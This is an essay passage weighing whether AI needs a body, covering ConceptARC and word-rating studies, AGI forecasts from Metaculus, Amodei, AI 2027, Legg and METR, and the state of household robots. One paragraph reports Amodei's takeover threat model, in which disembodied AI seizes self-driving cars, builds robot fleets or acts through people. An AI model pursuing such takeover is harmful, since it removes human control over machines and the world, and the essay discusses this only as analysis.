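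In the second study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new ConceptARC puzzles with ten test grids each and tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. The models averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. One possible reason for the gap is that the original puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data.

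The team also found evidence for the other camp. Qwen3.5-27B forms similar internal representations of puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the puzzles look different. The researchers compared each puzzle with two others, one of which shared its operation. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the puzzle with the shared operation had the closer representation in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. When they compared only puzzles with similar grids, the figure was 72 per cent. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers, but a system relying only on surface patterns would not be expected to form such general ideas.

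### Rating thousands of words

None of these puzzles isolates the role of the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests it more directly. The researchers took about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features. Seven of these, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, do not directly concern the senses or movement. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the foot or the torso. The researchers then collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They had to reword the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because a model kept answering that it had no body.

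As a standard, the team measured how well individual people agree with one another. The models agreed with people at least as well in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group (four models on seven features each), 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, which is the order embodied cognition predicts.

GPT-4 produced all six successes in the last two groups, and it is one of the two models that learned from images as well as text. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage across features. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. GPT-4's ratings for touch, and for actions of the hand and arm, matched individual people's ratings better than people's ratings matched each other. Training on images may therefore supply part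 of what seems to require a body. But GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies do not publish enough about how they train their models to separate the causes.

Xu and colleagues give two explanations for the poor match on bodily actions. Knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, or people may write less about how they move, which would leave a model with less text to learn from. The study cannot rule out the second explanation.

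Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to bring a model's ratings of words closer to human ratings without giving it a body. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on human ratings of 2,358 words. On a separate set of words, the correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on bodily actions, which its training data didn't cover. The model therefore didn't need a body to give humanlike ratings. A defender of embodied cognition can answer that the training ratings came from people with bodies, so the model still depended on bodily experience.

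The ratings may also reveal little about what a model understands. Wu and colleagues found that training on a question-and-answer version of the task hardly improved the ratings, so the skill seems to depend heavily on the format. Rating a word is different from using it, and a model might misjudge how much "swing" involves the torso and still write good instructions for pushing a child on a swing. The ratings in the Xu study come from 2023 models, and any gaps in their grasp of the body have not prevented later systems of this general kind from winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

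### Uneven ability and the missing body

In June 2026 Mitchell returned to her 2021 argument in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI systems, which can solve advanced mathematics problems but fail at something a child could do. She cites an Apple study that added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems like this than on the plain versions. Mitchell writes that such failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, though she does not report how 2026 models do on these problems.

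Her explanation begins with how people learn. They are curious, act on the world and care about the consequences, and they have bodies and a sense of self. LLMs have no body, no concept of themselves and no desires of their own. She complains, as she did in 2021, that most of the field treats these things as irrelevant to intelligence. She accepts that language captures an enormous amount of information about the world, but she thinks the strange errors show that if LLMs have world models, "those internal models are not like ours".

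That conclusion is reasonable, and the ARC studies support it. Saying that the models are different because they have no bodies goes further. Mitchell does not claim to have proved this, and the essay lists the lack of a body alongside other causes, including that LLMs learn by passively predicting the next word. Her other writing and the experiments give several reasons to doubt that the lack of a body is the main cause.

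In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview Quanta Magazine released in August 2026, Mitchell discusses AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence and recommends studying it as psychologists study babies and animals, with careful control experiments. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading unconscious signals in the questioner's face, and failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had a body, drives and considerable social skill, and he still reached the right answer by a shortcut, so shortcuts and uneven ability are not peculiar to minds without bodies.

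The pattern of errors is also a poor fit for the idea that models fail because they lack bodies. If that were the cause, models should do worst where bodily experience matters most. They do on the word ratings, but not on the puzzles. Embodied theories give special importance to spatial ideas such as up and down, which people learn through their bodies. Yet Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 73 per cent on above and below, but only 40 per cent on putting things in order, 36 per cent on same and different, and 33 per cent on counting. They suggest that the unusual way their puzzles display counts may explain part of the low counting score.

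There is also direct evidence that training data is a cause. Mondorf's team trained a tiny network called VARC from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 18 per cent of the test grids right and completely solved 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24, it got 77 per cent of the grids right and completely solved 58 per cent of the puzzles, more than any of the large models. The comparison is not fair, because the large models were given only three examples of each puzzle, but VARC's improvement shows that more data can remove much of the inconsistency in a system with neither a body nor language.

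Training methods also matter. On the text version of ConceptARC, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 15 per cent, while o3 scored 77. Neither has a body, so the difference must have another cause, probably o3's additional training in reasoning. Sutskever, who thinks prediction produces a world model, agrees with Mitchell that something important is still missing. In late 2025 he said these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

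The body might still explain why people need so little data. Participants in the ConceptARC study scored 73 per cent after seeing only a few examples of each puzzle, while Xu's team puts the text used to train GPT-3 at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. Years of handling objects may give people a head start that a language model needs far more text to make up. If so, lacking a body would hold AI back most where data are scarce. Mitchell had said that machines could not transfer their brilliance to new domains. When Quanta Magazine reminded her of this five years later, she answered that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in systems "trained on everything", especially in mathematics, but added that nobody has trained them on everything to do with being human.

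## Forecasts that leave the body out, 2023 to 2026

Few forecasters who expect AGI within about a decade have argued with Mitchell about the body. Most have defined what they are forecasting so that it doesn't need one. The effect on the forecast date is easiest to see on Metaculus, a public forecasting site with questions about two kinds of AGI.

### The robot and the model car

The harder question includes a physical task. According to the criteria reproduced on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or do something equivalent. It must also pass a very hard Turing test, in which it tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. It must average 90 per cent across a wide range of academic subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each, and solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first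 attempt. The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has tests that software alone could pass, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the version with the car, about three years and two months later. The medians that Longterm Wiki copied in the spring were April 2028 and August 2032, a gap of over four years. The harder question also has a tougher conversation test, so the robot accounts for only part of the gap. These forecasters therefore seem to think a capable body adds about three years at most.

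In a third question, forecasters estimate how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The median answer is 28 months, which would put superintelligence in early 2030, some months before a machine that can build the model car. Only 357 people answered that question, against about 1,900 for the car, and adding medians together gives only a rough estimate. Still, the combination suggests that many forecasters expect machines to surpass human thinking before they can assemble a model car from its instructions.

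### Targets without hands

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and has everything a remote worker has, including video, a keyboard and a mouse. It has no physical embodiment "other than living on a computer screen", but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment, and in theory design new ones. This definition treats a body as something a finished mind may operate, and leaves open Mitchell's question of whether that mind could have developed without one.

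*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, also introduces robots late. Each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next, and the milestones are a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence, all within 2027. In one of the scenario's branches, the United States then uses superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and manufacture robots. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a journalist asked Daniel Kokotajlo what 2030 might look like. He was unsure, but if things went well, he could imagine most people living much as before, near "special economic zones" full of robot factories.

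Since the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have published forecasts with explicit probabilities. The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their original model estimated the computation needed for this milestone from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Neither the milestone nor that measurement involves a physical task.

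Shane Legg's case is the most awkward for Mitchell, who had quoted his 2008 forecast that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s as an example of optimism. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. He has since divided it into grades, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks most people perform. Full AGI covers all of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and would follow three to six years later. In November 2026, the news site Digg reported that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 per cent.

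If that happens, the 2008 forecast will have been two or three years early, but much closer than the surveys Mitchell cited. However, minimal AGI may be an easier target than what Legg had in mind in 2008. He now expects full AGI in the early 2030s. Neither minimal nor full AGI requires a machine to be able to cook a meal.

Leaving out the body doesn't guarantee an early date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records. It defined AGI by non-physical work only, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel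 would agree such a system existed before 2100, and, if so, expected it in 2050.

| Forecast | Target | Physical task required? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Weakly general AI | No | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | General AI | Yes, assembling a model car or equivalent | Median November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | No | Median mid-2028 |
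| Legg | Minimal AGI | No | 65% before 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in non-physical work | No | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecast dates for the targets in the table that don't require a body are more than twenty years apart, so a forecast depends far more on what else the definition demands and how fast the forecaster expects progress to be than on whether a robot is required. Some people use no definition at all. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, neither named a test.

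### Cognitive work first, robots second

Amodei sets the body aside because he expects thinking alone to transform the world. His best example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is the bottleneck and that many more brilliant researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. An AI could supply that talent without a body of its own, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to run.

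This is persuasive about what powerful AI could achieve, but experiments still have to be done physically, and Amodei accepts that this would limit the AI's speed. Cells grow at their own rate, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. He also writes that intelligent agents must interact with the world "in order to accomplish things and also to learn", which is fairly close to what Mitchell believes. But he doesn't answer her doubt that a system without a body could have a Nobel Prize winner's intelligence, because he assumes in his definition of powerful AI that it can.

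Amodei's second argument is that such a system could soon acquire bodies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he considers the objection that AI systems in a data centre could not take over the world because they have no physical form. He answers that they could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. He adds that they might not even need bodies, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

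The AI 2027 scenario has the same order of events, with superhuman researchers arriving first and then solving robotics. This is plausible if the researchers arrive, but the scenario can't be used to show that they will. If first-rate research depends on abilities that come from having a body, they won't be there to solve robotics. If it doesn't, the remaining question is how fast robotics can advance. Amodei includes hardware among the things that more intelligence can speed up only so far. A robot hand learning to wash glasses has to break some, either in the real world or in a simulation good enough to replace it, which somebody has to build.

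Amodei also goes slightly beyond his evidence in arguing for an early date. He observes that AI systems improve predictably at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure", and a paragraph later concludes that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. But "everything" includes physical tasks such as folding laundry, which the trend he describes doesn't cover.

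### Acting without a body

Another possible reply is that the newest systems already perceive and act, so Mitchell's comparison of deep networks to a brain in a vat now looks dated. Amodei's list of interfaces describes a system that watches, listens, clicks, gives orders and sees the results.

ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the grid puzzles that Mitchell's group adapted, tests whether an AI system can learn by acting. It puts the system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal, model how the environment works, and plan. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Most of the shortfall in the lower score came from losing access to earlier reasoning, which has nothing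 to do with a body.

This is strong evidence against the claim that learning through action requires arms and legs. Mitchell can still say that a world on a screen is a poor substitute for a physical place such as a kitchen, because nothing in it is slippery or hot and the system exploring it is never hungry or afraid. But her argument would then depend on touch or drives, and she would need to show which intellectual abilities require them.

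### The record of failed limits

Short-timeline forecasters also point out that sceptics have often been wrong. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought absurdly fast.

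Todd attributes the progress to four things that kept working, none of which involves a body: training on more data and computation, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them work as agents. Mitchell had suggested a different approach, learning from how young children acquire common sense, as Alan Turing had proposed in 1950.

But mathematics is a poor test of her view. Her 2021 paper lists "solving complex mathematical problems" among the things that are easier for machines than for people, along with chess and Go. A forecaster who took Moravec's paradox seriously should have been less surprised by what happened in 2026 than the researchers in the survey. Conversation counts more against her view. She listed "carrying on a conversation" with walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines, and software without a body mastered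 conversation before robots could manage the walk.

Paid desk work is a better test than either, because most of these forecasts are about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on its new tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those tasks are mostly software, while the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the start, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3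 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Both tests consist entirely of computer work, so they provide very little evidence about plumbing. They are relevant to Mitchell's suggestion that the intelligence behind desk work may itself depend on having a body. A system without a body now completes two-fifths of these projects to a professional standard, up from a negligible share a year earlier. The rest may need something only bodily experience can teach, but the score doesn't show this, and such a fast rise makes it harder to believe. The rise also makes the experts' date of 2050 look late. In the same survey, their median forecast for METR's stricter measure, which requires 80 per cent success, was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

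Todd adds that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most forecasters expected. This doesn't settle how much of the economy AI can change by doing only desk work.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long thought that growth in computing power misleads people. Mitchell quotes him as saying that the field kept its picture of the mind as a computer for so long because ever-faster chips made researchers think they were making progress. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks made a related criticism of companies that train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores. A video shows where the hands go, but not what they feel. People depend on touch to handle things, and engineers have no store of touch data comparable to the text and images that made earlier successes possible. Mark Zuckerberg left touch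 out in 2015 when he said Facebook aimed to beat people at "all of the primary human senses" and listed vision, hearing, language and general cognition.

Brooks makes a good case that robots will be late, but his argument is about hands. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a broader argument. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times the text used to train the largest language models. He concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, and that machines must learn how the world works from richer data such as video. This supports Mitchell against anyone who thinks language is enough, but it gives less support to her view of the body, since a camera can collect video without hunger, fear or hands.

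Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, used Moravec's paradox to argue for timelines of decades. He thought success in mathematics was a bad guide to when machines would match skills that evolution has refined for far longer. This is probably the best use of the paradox in forecasting, because it predicts the order in which machines will match human skills without requiring that all intelligence be bodily. That order has held up for mathematics and housework. Desk work is in between, and the 2026 results favour the people who expected machines to do it soon.

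### Companions, cars and housework

Mitchell's abstract named three technologies that had turned out to be much harder to develop than many people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. She was right about that, but their progress since then has varied a great deal.

Conversational companions arrived first. ChatGPT came out 19 months after her paper, and it overcame the technical difficulty she described without a body. People now confide in chatbots, argue with them and fall in love with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, however, 68 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years.

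Self-driving cars have arrived late and in small numbers. By the end of 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with a fleet in the low thousands. Mitchell quotes a headline predicting ten million self-driving cars by 2020. She also quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who feared in 1984 that funding would collapse when autonomous vehicles failed to appear. An AI winter began about five years later. But investors kept putting large sums into AI after self-driving cars missed their 2020 date, mostly for systems that don't move.

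Mitchell's caution has held up best for housework. A self-driving car has a body of a sort, but it mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its control system had learned partly from images and text on the web, so knowledge gathered without a body was of some use to a robot. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. Customers could book a time for a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.
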